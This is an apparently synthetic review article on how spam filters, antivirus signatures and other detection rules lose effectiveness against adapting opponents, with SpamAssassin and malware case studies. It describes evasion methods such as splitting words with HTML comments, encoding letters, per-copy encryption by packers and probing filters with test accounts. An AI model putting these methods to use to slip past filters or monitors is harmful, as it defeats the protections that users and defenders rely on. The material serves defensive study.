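# How quickly defensive rules decay against adapting opponents: evidence from spam, malware and fraud detection

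## What a defensive rule is and how its decay is measured

Spam filters, antivirus programs, phishing blocklists and payment-fraud models all use tests set in advance to decide which incoming items to stop. People whose messages, programs or payments fail those tests have a reason to alter those items, and the tests tend to catch less as they age. The speed of this decline varies widely between kinds of test, and so do its causes, of which evasion is only one. Both matter to anyone who must set a rule before facing the opponent it is meant to stop, as a defender would against an AI attacker that adapts faster than people do.

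Obfuscation means disguising content so that it works as before but no longer matches a rule. In email, for example, a filter blocks messages that contain the word "viagra", so the sender writes "v.ia.g.ra", which a person can easily read but a simple word match misses. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) gives this example and describes several rounds of the exchange between spammers and filters. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and mail programs filtered on them. When filters began to scan the body of the message, spammers broke up telltale words with stray punctuation or with HTML comments, which are invisible to the reader. Some filters then stripped out the punctuation before scanning and treated its presence as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary English words to confuse filters that weigh vocabulary.

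### Rules, recall and drift

A defensive rule is any fixed test used to decide what to block. It may be a pattern someone wrote by hand, an entry on a list of bad web addresses, or a signature, which is a pattern that identifies known malware (malicious software). A signature can be as narrow as a hash, a fingerprint of a file's exact bytes that changes if one byte changes, or it can match a stretch of code that many variants share. A machine-learning model also counts as a rule as long as it is left unchanged.

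Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious items that a rule catches. A filter that stops 80 out of 100 spam messages has a recall of 80%. A false positive is a legitimate item that the rule wrongly blocks or flags. Fawcett explains that defenders fear false positives more than misses because a missed spam message is a slight irritation, while a deleted legitimate message may have been important. After even a few such errors, users go back to searching their spam folders, which defeats the purpose of having a filter.

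A defender can often win back lost recall by broadening the rule and accepting more false positives, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024), a study from the antivirus company Avast, therefore compares models with the detection threshold set to give a chosen false-positive rate.

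Concept drift is the general term for change over time in the data, or in what distinguishes bad from good. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. Let x be the features of an item (the words in a message, say), y its true label, and P_t(x, y) the joint probability of the two at time t. Drift has occurred when P_t(x, y) ≠ P_{t+δ}(x, y) for some δ > 0. The link between features and label may have changed, as when a wave of bank-transfer frauds turned the word "nigeria" from a weak sign of spam into a strong one. Or some features may have become more common while still indicating the same thing. The definition does not mention causes, and Barboza and colleagues point out that drifts with different causes can look the same in the joint distribution.

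Adversarial drift is concept drift that opponents cause by reacting to the defence. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish it from other concept drift by three features: only the malicious items change, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and its purpose is to defeat that classifier. The defender's choice of model therefore has some influence on the direction of the drift.

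### Classification against an opponent who reacts

Fawcett urged data-mining researchers, who were used to analysing static data, to study spam partly because it changes during analysis. Soon after, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalised the problem by treating spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Learning methods that coped with concept drift already existed, but Dalvi and colleagues thought they fell short because they let the data change over time without letting the change depend on the classifier itself.

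In their model, both sides have costs. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. For a blocked message x, gap(x) is the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes to x that lowers the total by at least gap(x), and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from getting the message through.

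Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer attacking a filter, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spams. Once the spammer could add about twenty well-chosen words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer's strategy missed 93. To imitate drift without an opponent, they also trained the filter on one collection of mail and tested it on another. The results were only marginally worse than when they used the same collection for both, so the informed spammer did far more damage than the change of mail. Because this spammer knew every parameter of the filter and responded at once, the experiment gives an idea of how badly a filter can fail but not how quickly.

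### Three ways to measure decay

The most direct way to measure how quickly a defence decays is the frozen test, in which testers stop updating it on a certain date and measure its performance on attacks that appear later. Testers have done this with antivirus products, and researchers do it with classifiers that they train on early samples and test on later months. The training samples must predate the test period, because otherwise the model has information that would not have been available in real use. Bošanský and colleagues deliberately give one model some samples from the test period and use it as a benchmark, alongside a regularly retrained model, which is the realistic alternative to a frozen one. If even the benchmark model does badly in a given month, that month's malware was hard to classify, and the age of the other models does not explain their poor results.

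A frozen test clearly measures how much protection a defender loses by not updating, but it is a weaker measure of adaptation. The attackers whose later work supplies the test items faced the live, updated products of the day, not the frozen copy. If the frozen model was a research classifier that nobody had deployed, they could not have reacted to it. Any evasion that the test detects is evasion of other defences that happen to resemble the frozen model.

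Another way to measure decay is to run old and new versions of a defence on the same dated archive. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) did this with successive releases of a spam filter in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. Month-to-month changes in one version's results show how the spam changed, while differences between versions in the same month show what the developers added. A single set of tests can still be used to follow individual tricks over time. For example, Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, applied the tests of the open-source filter SpamAssassin to 169,274 spams from a five-year period.

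Tests on archived spam have their own biases. The developers of a later version may have studied the archived spam, which would inflate the new version's results on old mail. Archived spam is also not typical of what an ordinary user receives. Fawcett warns that site owners keep most of these collections, drawing on administrators' mailboxes and sometimes on "spam traps", addresses that exist only to attract spam.

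Another way to measure decay is to track a single rule's hits over time. A 2005 post on jmason.ie, the weblog of SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason, did this for a rule that spent four months in the code repository before release. The rule's effectiveness stayed about even during those months, declined a little more after release, and then trailed off very slowly. A decline that starts at release suggests that spammers noticed the rule, whereas one already under way must have another cause. However, hit counts are also affected by other changes in the mail. Mason's graph ends in a huge spike of spam, which he attributed to the Sober.Q malware and which vanished after a week or so.

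### The half-life of a rule

Studies report decay over days, months or years, and a common unit makes them easier to compare. Suppose that recall falls at a constant proportional rate λ. Then recall at time t is

R(t) = R₀ · e^(−λt),

where R₀ is the recall at release. The half-life is the time at which R(t) = R₀/2, which gives ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. Two measurements are enough to find λ, because λ = ln(R₀/R(t))/t.

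A hypothetical rule has a recall of 80% at release and 60% after 30 days. If recall decays exponentially, λ = ln(0.80/0.60)/30 ≈ 0.0096 per day, so the rule loses just under 1% of its remaining recall each day and has a half-life of about 72 days. Recall would be 40% after 72 days and 20% after 144. The same two measurements also fit a straight line, on which recall reaches 40% after 60 days and zero after 120, so any extrapolation depends on the choice of curve.

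The exponential form assumes that everything the rule still catches is equally likely to evade it the next day, but real opponents adapt at different rates. For example, a rule might initially catch 80% of spam, with half of the caught spam coming from senders who abandon the pattern with a half-life of 10 days and half from senders who never change. Recall would fall to 45% in the first month. An exponential curve fitted to that drop would have a half-life of 36 days and predict recall below 3% after six months, when actual recall would be 40%.

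Curves can also decline unevenly or not decline at all. Fawcett measured how often particular words appeared in spam from 2002 and found overlapping constant, periodic and episodic patterns. The word "christmas", for example, surged late in the year, presumably as part of an annual pattern. When Dalvi and colleagues ran their game for many rounds, the filter's performance alternated between two values. The spammer added innocent-looking words, the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent, the spammer dropped them, and two rounds later they worked again. A half-life can conveniently summarize a decline between two dates, but using it to predict performance at a third date requires some evidence about the shape of the curve.

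### Four causes of a measured fall

If a study finds a fall from 80% to 60% in a month, opponents may have reacted to the rule. There is good evidence that some do. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites the finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results and revise the code until nothing flags it.

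A filter's recall also changes when spammers arrive or leave, even if no individual spammer alters a word. New spammers may happen to do things another way without ever having heard of the filter's rules. The bank-transfer fraud that made "nigeria" a spam word appeared in one archive in a burst during a single week of 2002 and declined after arrests, though imitators kept variants going.

Changes in legitimate activity can also lower a rule's recall, even though recall counts only malicious items. If honest senders take up a phrase that the rule blocks, the defender has to narrow the rule to avoid false positives, and recall falls. Other performance measures are affected more directly. In data that Fawcett reproduces, the share of spam in one user's daily mail ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. For a filter with 80% recall that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail, about one flagged message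 in 720 would be legitimate on the 90% day and about one in 39 on the 32% day, with no change in the filter or the spam. Studies that report accuracy, or the F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are malicious), can therefore show a decline caused only by a change in the proportion of malicious items.

This kind of change can happen without an opponent. *Using Learning-based Filters to Detect Rule-based Filtering Obsolescence* (Wolinski, Vichot and Stricker, 2000) describes hand-written rules that selected news stories by topic for a French financial institution. Over time, the rules missed relevant stories and selected irrelevant ones. When Compagnie Générale des Eaux became Vivendi, a filter for the old name missed stories about the company. When two German banks merged, journalists shortened the new name to BHV, which was already the initials of a Paris department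 store. Wolinski and colleagues concede that the evidence of decline came more from users' observations than from measurement, so the case shows that such decay happens but gives little evidence of its speed.

The remaining cause is the fitting effect. A rule built on past samples performs best on those samples and worse on later ones, even if no opponent reacts. In April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon abated, and Fawcett notes that few of the terms peculiar to it kept much predictive power. A rule written at its height would have performed well in April and poorly by summer, and its hits would have fallen just as if spammers had learned to evade it.

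Of the four causes of decay, only opponents' reaction to the rule is adaptation. A fall in performance counts as adaptation if it would not have happened had the defender written the rule but never switched it on. The other three causes (new gangs, new habits among honest users and a poor fit to the next month's material) would have occurred anyway. The distinction matters for forecasts because opponents who adapt faster speed up their reaction to the rule but do not affect the timing of other changes, such as those in company names and Christmas mail.

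Researchers can separate some causes of decay after the fact. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the first six months of a five-year collection of Android apps and compared it with models that had also seen half of each test month. They focused on the five largest malware families. Giving a model the month's legitimate apps as well as its malware made little difference, so changes in legitimate apps were not the main problem. Two families accounted for most of the drop in performance. One of them, Dnotua, was absent from the first six months. A model trained on early Dnotua samples caught 98.7% of the later ones, so the family had scarcely changed and the damage came from its arrival. The other, Airpush, was present from the start, but a model trained only on its early samples caught just 51% of the later ones.

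Airpush had changed, but this does not show why. Malware authors fix bugs and add functions like other programmers, and new compilers and libraries can alter the finished file without the author intending it. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists both as causes of change, alongside deliberate evasion. A dated collection of samples records the changes but seldom the motives for them.

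Showing that opponents reacted to a rule requires an experiment in which only some of them face it. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot show this, because they raise the same alarm whatever caused the change. Their own method replaces the model's decisions on part of the traffic with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at intervals, and checks whether the items that arrive next change with it. It worked well on artificial data. A bank or mail provider using this method would have to let through some items it believed to be malicious, which may help to explain why Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected drift caused by a model's own decisions. An antivirus company that sends the same signature to every customer also has no untreated group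 for comparison.

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018), a study by university and Facebook researchers, tested defenses against services that sell Instagram likes and followers by operating their customers' accounts. The researchers divided accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks in 2017, Instagram immediately blocked any actions above a daily limit in one group, quietly removed excess follows a day later in another, and used a third as a control. The services reacted to blocked follows immediately, cutting their activity to just under the limit and probing it from then on, apparently by an automatic process. Only one service responded to blocked likes, and it took three weeks, perhaps because it first had to write the code to detect a block. None of them reacted to the delayed removals, even when Instagram extended these to 90% of the services' accounts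 for a week. Instagram then kept blocking likes for some months, and by the end every service had moved its likes to other networks, where the rule did not apply.

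## Spam filter rules: SpamAssassin from 2002 to 2010

Studies of email filters have no control group like the one on Instagram, but they can draw on a long public record. The developers of SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, publish every rule they write, so anyone can run an old release on archived spam from any year. Researchers who have done this find that many rules match far less spam after a few years, while others remain effective. It is much harder to show from their data that spammers were reacting to the rules.

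### Points and a threshold

Most SpamAssassin rules are regular expressions, patterns that match text in the body or header of a message. Guerra and colleagues give the example `/V(?:agira|igara|iaggra|iaegra)/i`, which matches four misspellings of "Viagra". Each rule has a score. The filter adds the scores of the rules that match a message and classifies the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold, usually 5.0.

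SpamAssassin's list of tests for its 2.6 series gives hundreds of these scores. In the simplest configuration, a message identifier that imitated Microsoft's Outlook Express added 4.4 points, a subject line with "gappy" text (such as "V.i.a.g.r.a") added 2.3, and a subject entirely in capitals added 0.55. A message with the first two features scored 6.7 and counted as spam. If the spammer corrected the identifier, the score fell to 2.3 and the message got through, although the rule for gappy text still matched.

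The number of messages that a rule matches is a poor guide to the whole filter's recall. The average spam in Irwin and Friedman's collection matched about nine tests, so a message that evaded one rule often still matched others. But if a message scored only just over the threshold, evading one rule was enough to get it past the filter.

### Disguised words and forged headers

In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, a talk about research at the security company Sophos, Graham-Cumming (2004) described the tricks spammers were using. They put stray symbols into words, or split words with HTML, the markup language of web pages, by inserting a comment, as in `V<!-- comment -->iagra`, or a zero-width image. They also added friendly paragraphs in white text on a white background, which the filter would process but recipients would not see. In the most elaborate trick, the spammer cut the message into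 the columns of a table, so that whole words appeared only when a mail program displayed the columns side by side. Of 28 million spams that Sophos's traps collected between July 2003 and April 2004, 80% contained a trick.

Spammers also replaced letters with numeric codes, so that "free" became `fr&#101;e`. In *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox*, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) explain that mail servers' filters did not detect the word because complex HTML processing took too much computing power.

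The header of an email records who sent it, which program wrote it and which computers relayed it. Much spam had false entries in its header. Spamware, the bulk-mailing software used by spammers, often imitated ordinary mail programs but got details wrong, such as the format of the date or message identifier. In a presentation on tracing spammers, Secure Science Corp. (2004) listed another clue, a mismatch between the name a sending computer gave and its network address.

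The tricks spammers use to disguise words can help a filter identify spam. Few honest senders have any reason to write an ordinary "e" as a code, so a rule can match the code instead of the word. Graham-Cumming observed that some spammers had realised this, and that the share of spam without tricks was growing. A fall in the use of one trick does not necessarily mean that the filter catches less, because a spammer who avoids a rule against HTML comments by writing "Viagra" plainly will match the rule for that word instead.

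### Six releases on one archive

Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2,223,353 spam messages that traps had collected between 1998 and early 2010. They used only the rules that examine the message itself and switched off blacklists and other outside sources, because they could not always recover what these had contained in earlier years.

The developers replaced much of the ruleset between releases:

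| Release | Date in Guerra and colleagues | Date in the project's records | Rules | Removed since previous | Added since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | – | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | after 23 September 2003 | 591 | 347 | 283 |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 22 September 2004 | 463 | 315 | 187 |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 14 September 2005 | 500 | 122 | 159 |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 2 May 2007 | 636 | 231 | 367 |
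| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 26 January 2010 | 475 | 253 | 92 |

Guerra and colleagues date all of the last five releases too early. According to SpamAssassin's change log (2003), even version 2.60 was not ready until 23 September 2003, so removing 347 of the 655 original rules took at least eleven months, not nine. The dates used here for the later releases come from SpamAssassin's wiki, its news page, Justin Mason's weblog post *SpamAssassin 3.2.0!* (2007) and an announcement by the Apache Software Foundation (2010), which oversees the project.

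If rules were removed at a constant rate, the corrected dates imply that half of a release's rules left the ruleset in less than a year for 2.6.4, about 2.2 years for 3.0.0, 1.8 years for 3.1.0 and 3.7 years for 3.2.0. Irwin and Friedman's figures are similar for the move from the 3.1 series to the 3.2 series, which only 383 of 795 tests survived.

Guerra and colleagues treat the removals as evidence that some rules had become outdated. Developers can also drop or weaken a rule for other reasons, such as false positives. In SpamAssassin's *Bug 2914* (2004), for example, a developer explained that a rule against HTML comments was probably matching encoded file attachments. The removal rate therefore measures the developers' overall maintenance, only part of which was a response to changes in spam.

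### Which release matched best

Guerra and colleagues also counted how many rules from each release matched each spam message, and treated the release with the most matches as the best for that message. Release 3.2.0 was best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Except for the oldest release, which had no earlier release to compare it with, every release did best on spam from the year before it came out. They think spammers began dropping their old tactics as soon as each new release appeared.

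The fitting effect would produce the same peak. Developers preparing a release in 2006 wrote rules for the spam they were then receiving, and those rules would have matched the spam of 2006 better than that of 2007 even if nobody had released them. The corrected dates further weaken the case that spammers reacted to the rules. Releases 3.0.0 and 3.1.0 both came out in September, after more than two thirds of the year's spam had been sent. Spammers could have read new rules in the public code repository before their release, but the rule that Mason tracked stayed effective during that stage.

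A change in the archive may explain part of the fall in 2007. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), who studied the same archive in *Is Email Business Dying?*, report that its owner attributed a 2006 spike in volume to one trap. That trap accepted mail to a wildcard address and received more and more spam, most of it duplicates of messages that other traps had caught. It went out of use after 2006. Guerra and colleagues, who do not mention the trap, noticed that peculiarities in the 2006 spam quickly disappeared and attributed this to the release of SpamAssassin 3.2.0.

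They also counted how many of each release's new rules matched the average spam in each year. This number fell after the release date for every release except 3.3.0, which was too recent to judge. It fell most slowly for 2.4.3, but that was the oldest release in the study, so all 655 of its rules counted as new, including any that had already lasted through several earlier versions. Such rules may decay more slowly than average.

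### Four groups of spam

The comparison of best releases does not measure recall. A release may match fewer rules than its successor and still give a message more than five points. Guerra and colleagues therefore recorded which of the six releases would have flagged each message, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the messages into groups with similar results. It found four groups:

| Group | Share of archive | Release 2.4.3 | Release 2.6.4 | Release 3.0.0 | Release 3.1.0 | Release 3.2.0 | Release 3.3.0 |
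|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 3.2.0 on | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught only by 3.3.0 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Missed by most releases | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

Guerra and colleagues suggest that the classical group is made up of messages that use well-known words such as "Viagra" without disguise. These messages were the most common kind of spam until about 2004 and still made up about 20% of spam in 2010.

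The second group then took its place. No release caught this group reliably until 3.2.0, about three years later, so in this case the developers were slower than the spammers. The spammers were also slow to respond to 3.2.0. It flagged nearly all of these messages, but they still made up almost half of the spam in 2010. Counting the classical messages as well, the content rules in 3.2.0 alone would have caught about two thirds of the spam in early 2010, nearly three years after its release. This decline is much slower than the fall from 65% to 30% in a single year would suggest.

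Spam that only version 3.3.0 caught made up less than 10% of all spam each year until 2007, and then its share grew. Guerra and colleagues infer from this and similar cases that SpamAssassin's developers mostly wrote rules for kinds of spam that had reached about 10% of the total. The messages that most releases missed date mainly from before 2002. Earlier versions probably caught them before the developers removed rules that no longer seemed useful. This group was growing slightly again by 2010. Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters, since spammers at any time use techniques from several different years.

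The archive contains no legitimate mail, so these results do not include false positives. Some of the improvement between releases could come from stricter scoring. A normal installation would probably have caught more spam, because it would also have used the blacklists and other sources that the test left out.

### Techniques that disappeared and techniques that spread

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) tracked individual spam techniques by applying 495 SpamAssassin tests to several years of spam. They called a technique extinct if its share of spam fell to or near zero during the study, and coexistent if it kept a steady share to the end even though filters could detect it. They called it complex if its share fluctuated strongly or showed a mixture of trends. They classified 48% of the tests as extinct, 13% as coexistent and 39% as complex.

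Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on their own collection, which ran from July 2003 to August 2007, and found that 51% were extinct, 31% coexistent and 18% complex. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent some. Let f(s, n) be the share of month n's spam that matches test s. The test is complex if the sum of its monthly changes,

c(s) = Σ |f(s, n) − f(s, n+1)|,

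reaches a cutoff that they chose after looking at the results. Every other test earns points for months in which it matched something and loses points for months in which it matched nothing. Recent months have the most weight, and a test with no match in the final month loses 1,000 points. Tests with a positive total are coexistent and the rest are extinct.

Under these criteria, a test that never matched anything counts as extinct. A test for a rare technique can also count as extinct just because it matched nothing in the last month. The collection averaged only 3,385 spams a month, so a technique that appeared in one spam in 10,000 would be absent from most months. A test that matched one message in each of the last two months, however, would count as coexistent even if it had never matched anything before.

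Irwin and Friedman describe their comparison with Pu and Webb as severely limited. Their spam came from only two sources, both in South Africa, and amounted to less than a tenth of Pu and Webb's monthly volume. They also used a later version of SpamAssassin, in which many of the tests were different. Both studies classified about half of the tests as extinct, but their methods differed so much that this could easily be a coincidence. Neither classification uses the date each rule appeared, so the percentages cannot show whether filters caused the extinctions.

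Guerra and colleagues compared the use of each technique before and after the release that first detected it, and found that most became less common. Fake Outlook identifiers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, identifiers with a row of zeroes from 15% to almost none, and subject lines in capitals from 13% to 1%. These figures are averages over several years before and after each release, so they do not show how quickly use fell. Some decline would probably have occurred even if spammers had not reacted, because developers tend to write rules for techniques that are common at the time.

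Several techniques became more common after SpamAssassin began to detect them. The share of spam with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. Five of the ten clearest examples that Guerra and colleagues list involve the name the sending computer gives for itself. One of these patterns rose from 2% to 9% of spam. These patterns probably spread because spammers were moving to networks of hijacked home computers, which produced them. If so, this move outweighed any pressure from the rules.

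### Did filters drive out HTML obfuscation?

The use of HTML to hide words is the best-documented case of a spam technique dying out. Pu and Webb found that its use rose in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year. They suggested that spammers were abandoning it because filters could now detect it. In support, Guerra and colleagues point out that a set of rules named HTML_OBFUSCATE first appeared in SpamAssassin 3.0.0, in 2004.

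The rules released in SpamAssassin 3.0.0 cannot have started the decline in spam with HTML comments, because that version came out in September 2004, about nine months after the decline began. In Sophos's traps, the share of such spam was already falling between July 2003 and April 2004. An earlier rule might have started the decline. Apache's *20 body tests*, a rule file from SpamAssassin 2.4.4, already included OBFUSCATING_COMMENT, a rule against comments that break up text. Commercial filters may also have detected the trick. OBFUSCATING_COMMENT was still in *20_html_tests.cf* for version 4.0.2, long after the period of these studies, but its presence there does not show how much spam it still catches.

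Figures from Microsoft's Hotmail are better evidence that spammers reacted to filters. Goodman and colleagues report that in 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used numeric codes for letters. This trick was easy to detect, and spammers stopped using it shortly after Microsoft and others began to detect it, so that by 2004 its share was 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that used comments and other tags to break up words rose from 7% to 15%. This trick had many variants, some of them hard to detect.

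These two tricks served the same purpose and reached the same mail service, so a general change in the spam business should have affected both similarly. Their opposite trends are what one would expect if spammers were watching which messages got through. But two measurements about a year apart give little idea of how quickly spammers switched. The rise at Hotmail seems to conflict with the decline in Sophos's traps, but Sophos counted only comments, while the Hotmail figure included other tags, and the two may not have received the same spam.

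### One rule's history

In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, Mason followed MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS, a rule that lasted longer than most people might expect, given that anyone could read it. An email with several parts contains a line of text that marks the boundary between them, and this rule matched a format that certain spamware used for that line. It matched 17.5% of the project's spam from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate mail.

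A contributor proposed the rule on 15 May 2004, and it was in the public repository a day later. It lost little effectiveness after that publication or after its release in September, and a year after publication it still matched a good portion of spam. Spammers had a strong incentive to evade it, because in one configuration of the 2.6 series it was worth 8.6 points, enough to block a message by itself. Mason chose this rule to show that some very successful rules can last a long time, so it is not typical.

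Mason offered two explanations, which he called speculation. He suggested that many spammers used pirated spamware and could not get updates. He also suggested that SpamAssassin was not an important target compared with the filters at AOL, then a large internet provider, which had more users and, in his view, more gullible ones.

SpamAssassin's wiki page *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* gives some support to the first explanation. According to the page, most spammers no longer developed their own software by the time it was written. After a new rule appeared, the makers of the spamware had to release a new version and their customers had to install it, which could take several months. Many spammers kept using old versions for years. Secure Science Corp. thought that most spammers did write their own tools, but agreed that they didn't change them until the tools stopped working. Some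 spammers didn't even change their text. The phrase "My wife, Jody" appeared in chain letters in the 1990s, and a rule against it was still matching spam many years later.

The same wiki page describes how spammers evaded a secret rule at AOL, which compared hashes of messages to recognise copies of known spam. Spamware makers began adding random text to each copy, which changed its hash. SpamAssassin's developers at first assumed the target was one of the public systems that worked similarly, but the documentation of one spamware program showed that it was AOL's. The developers concluded that spammers had worked out AOL's method by trial and error, possibly with test accounts. Spammers evaded AOL's rule even though it was secret, while a public rule that protected fewer people lasted for at least a year.

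Goodman and colleagues describe similar testing at Hotmail, where spammers opened accounts and sent themselves messages until they found a version that passed. Some of Microsoft's techniques had worked well on a wide range of old mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Goodman and colleagues do not report how much recall the filters lost in that week. The timescale is still very different from that of Mason's rule, plausibly because of the number of mailboxes behind each filter. Large providers generally attracted more effort from spammers. According to notes on SpamAssassin's wiki from a 2004 talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft, the average number of tricks per spam at Hotmail rose from 1.33 to 1.73 in about a year. Over much of the same period, however, spam without tricks was becoming more common in Sophos's traps.

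### Slow change and constant maintenance

Some spam researchers at the time doubted that spam changed quickly. In *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a message to an internet research group on spam, Terry Sullivan reported on an analysis of about 2,500 spams spanning two and a half years. He found that spam changed very slowly, with long stable periods between bursts of change.

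Guerra and colleagues summarise the method that Sullivan presented the following year. He ran SpamAssassin's rules on the messages and used principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few composite ones. Two composite variables retained 86% of the information. The one that retained 70% did not change over time, but the one that retained 16% did.

Juntunen, who had supplied spam for Sullivan's work, cited the result to developers of another filter (*spambayes-dev Digest, Vol 12, Issue 15*, 2004). One of them, Skip Montanaro, replied that a filter based on two variables with 86% of the information could still catch far less than the 99% of spam that a good filter needs to catch. Juntunen agreed. Blocking messages that consisted only of HTML, the most common feature in his own collection, would have stopped about 37% of it.

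Sullivan's method may also understate the amount of change. Juntunen had processed his spam with a single version of SpamAssassin, so the results would miss any new trick for which that version had no rule. A spammer also does not have to change much, because a message can get through if he removes just the one or two features that put it over the threshold.

Goodman and colleagues tested new and old machine-learning filters on new and old email and found that the age of the email made no material difference to performance. However, filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on email only a few weeks older. Spam was evidently changing quickly enough to make filters out of date, but it was not becoming harder to detect for filters trained on current examples. Goodman and colleagues thought that spammers might simply be rotating from one technique to another.

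A student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), followed the filter and the spam over two years and found no substantial change in the filter's effectiveness. Around the same time, SpamAssassin's developers were replacing about half their rules from one major release to the next.

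## Antivirus signatures: changing files and frozen products

Some spammers took months to drop a pattern that filters recognised, because they had to wait for a new version of their bulk-mailing software. Malware authors can automate changes to their files so that every victim receives a different one. A rule that matches one exact file then misses the next copy, while broader rules can keep working for weeks or months. Testing organisations have also frozen whole antivirus products for a week or more, measured how much new malware they still caught, and found that detection declined over a matter of days.

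### From file hashes to behaviour rules

The narrowest antivirus rule, the hash of a known malicious file, almost never causes a false positive but fails as soon as one byte of the file changes. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GoldMax, which first reached VirusTotal in September 2020 and reappeared in June 2021 with a new hash. A fuzzy hash, which gives similar results for similar files, matched both versions.

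Analysts often write generic patterns, which match code or text that many variants share, in YARA, a language for describing the contents of files. A YARA rule still matches when other parts of the file change, but it can also match harmless programs that contain the same code. Good rules take time to write. *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering* (2020) describes how three malware analysts set out to write rules for 24 malware families. Two never finished because other work took priority. The third, who had no competing duties, needed two weeks. A program called AutoYara produced useful rules for 21 of the families, with few or no false positives on more than 400,000 test files.

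A behaviour rule matches what a program does when it runs, such as changing system settings or encrypting the user's documents. Altering the malware's file is not enough to evade the rule, because the new copy still does the same things. But the malware has to start before the rule can stop it. In *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), by the independent organisation AV-Comparatives, some products warned about one component of a malicious program but let the program continue its other actions. Most products combine all these kinds of rule, and many add trained classifiers.

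### How one program becomes many files

Polymorphism often relies on a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small loader to restore it. Let B be the malicious program, L the loader and k an encryption key. The file on disk is then

F = L + k + E_k(B),

where E_k(B) is B encrypted with the key k. When the victim opens the file, L uses k to recover B in the computer's memory and then runs it. To make another copy, the author's software picks a new key and encrypts B again. A server can do this for every download at almost no cost.

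When malware encrypts its main code with a new key for each copy, most of the bytes in the file change, so the hash of one copy does not match the next. A pattern taken from the main code fails too, because that code is never on the disk in readable form. A pattern taken from the loader, which decrypts the main code, matches every copy until the malware author changes the loader too, for instance by inserting instructions that do nothing. Once decrypted in memory, however, the main code is the same every time, and so is its behaviour.

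Patterns for loaders work in practice. In *The Polymorphism Maze*, Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues (2025) applied YARA rules for the loaders of 20 common packers to a large collection of malware and found matches in 36.5% of the files. But developers of legitimate software also use packers to protect their code from copying, so a product that blocked every packed file would block many harmless programs. One supposed malware family in the collection turned out to be a commercial protection tool.

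Malware authors can also vary a file without packing it. Bebloh samples differed only in a version number in the header, and Lebreat samples had random strings in place of the usual section names. With some viruses, the infected files vary without any effort from the malware's author, because the virus attaches itself to harmless programs and each combination has its own hash. Vitale and colleagues identified 20 families of this kind, and in two of them the virus itself never changed.

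### Hashes that last for seconds

The best-known figures on the lifespan of hashes come from the annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, an American telecommunications company. Verizon (2015) found that 70–90% of malware samples, depending on the source, had hashes seen at only one organisation. Verizon (2016) compared almost 3.8 million hashes and found only about 20,000, or 0.5%, at more than one organisation. In one of the larger datasets, 99% of hashes appeared for 58 seconds or less, and most malware appeared only once.

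These figures are now a decade old. The 58 seconds are the time between the first and last sightings of a file, so a file that appears once has a lifespan of zero, whether or not any product had a rule against it. A defender who added a file's hash to a list after the first sighting would usually never see that file again, but the figure does not show that attackers needed less than a minute to evade a hash.

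Verizon attributed the short lifespans to hackers modifying their code to avoid detection. The hackers are responding to hash matching in general, and rarely to a particular hash. They change every copy in advance, without waiting to learn whether anyone has listed the previous one. A half-life is not much use for describing a rule that matches a single hash, because the rule's recall on future copies is close to zero from the start.

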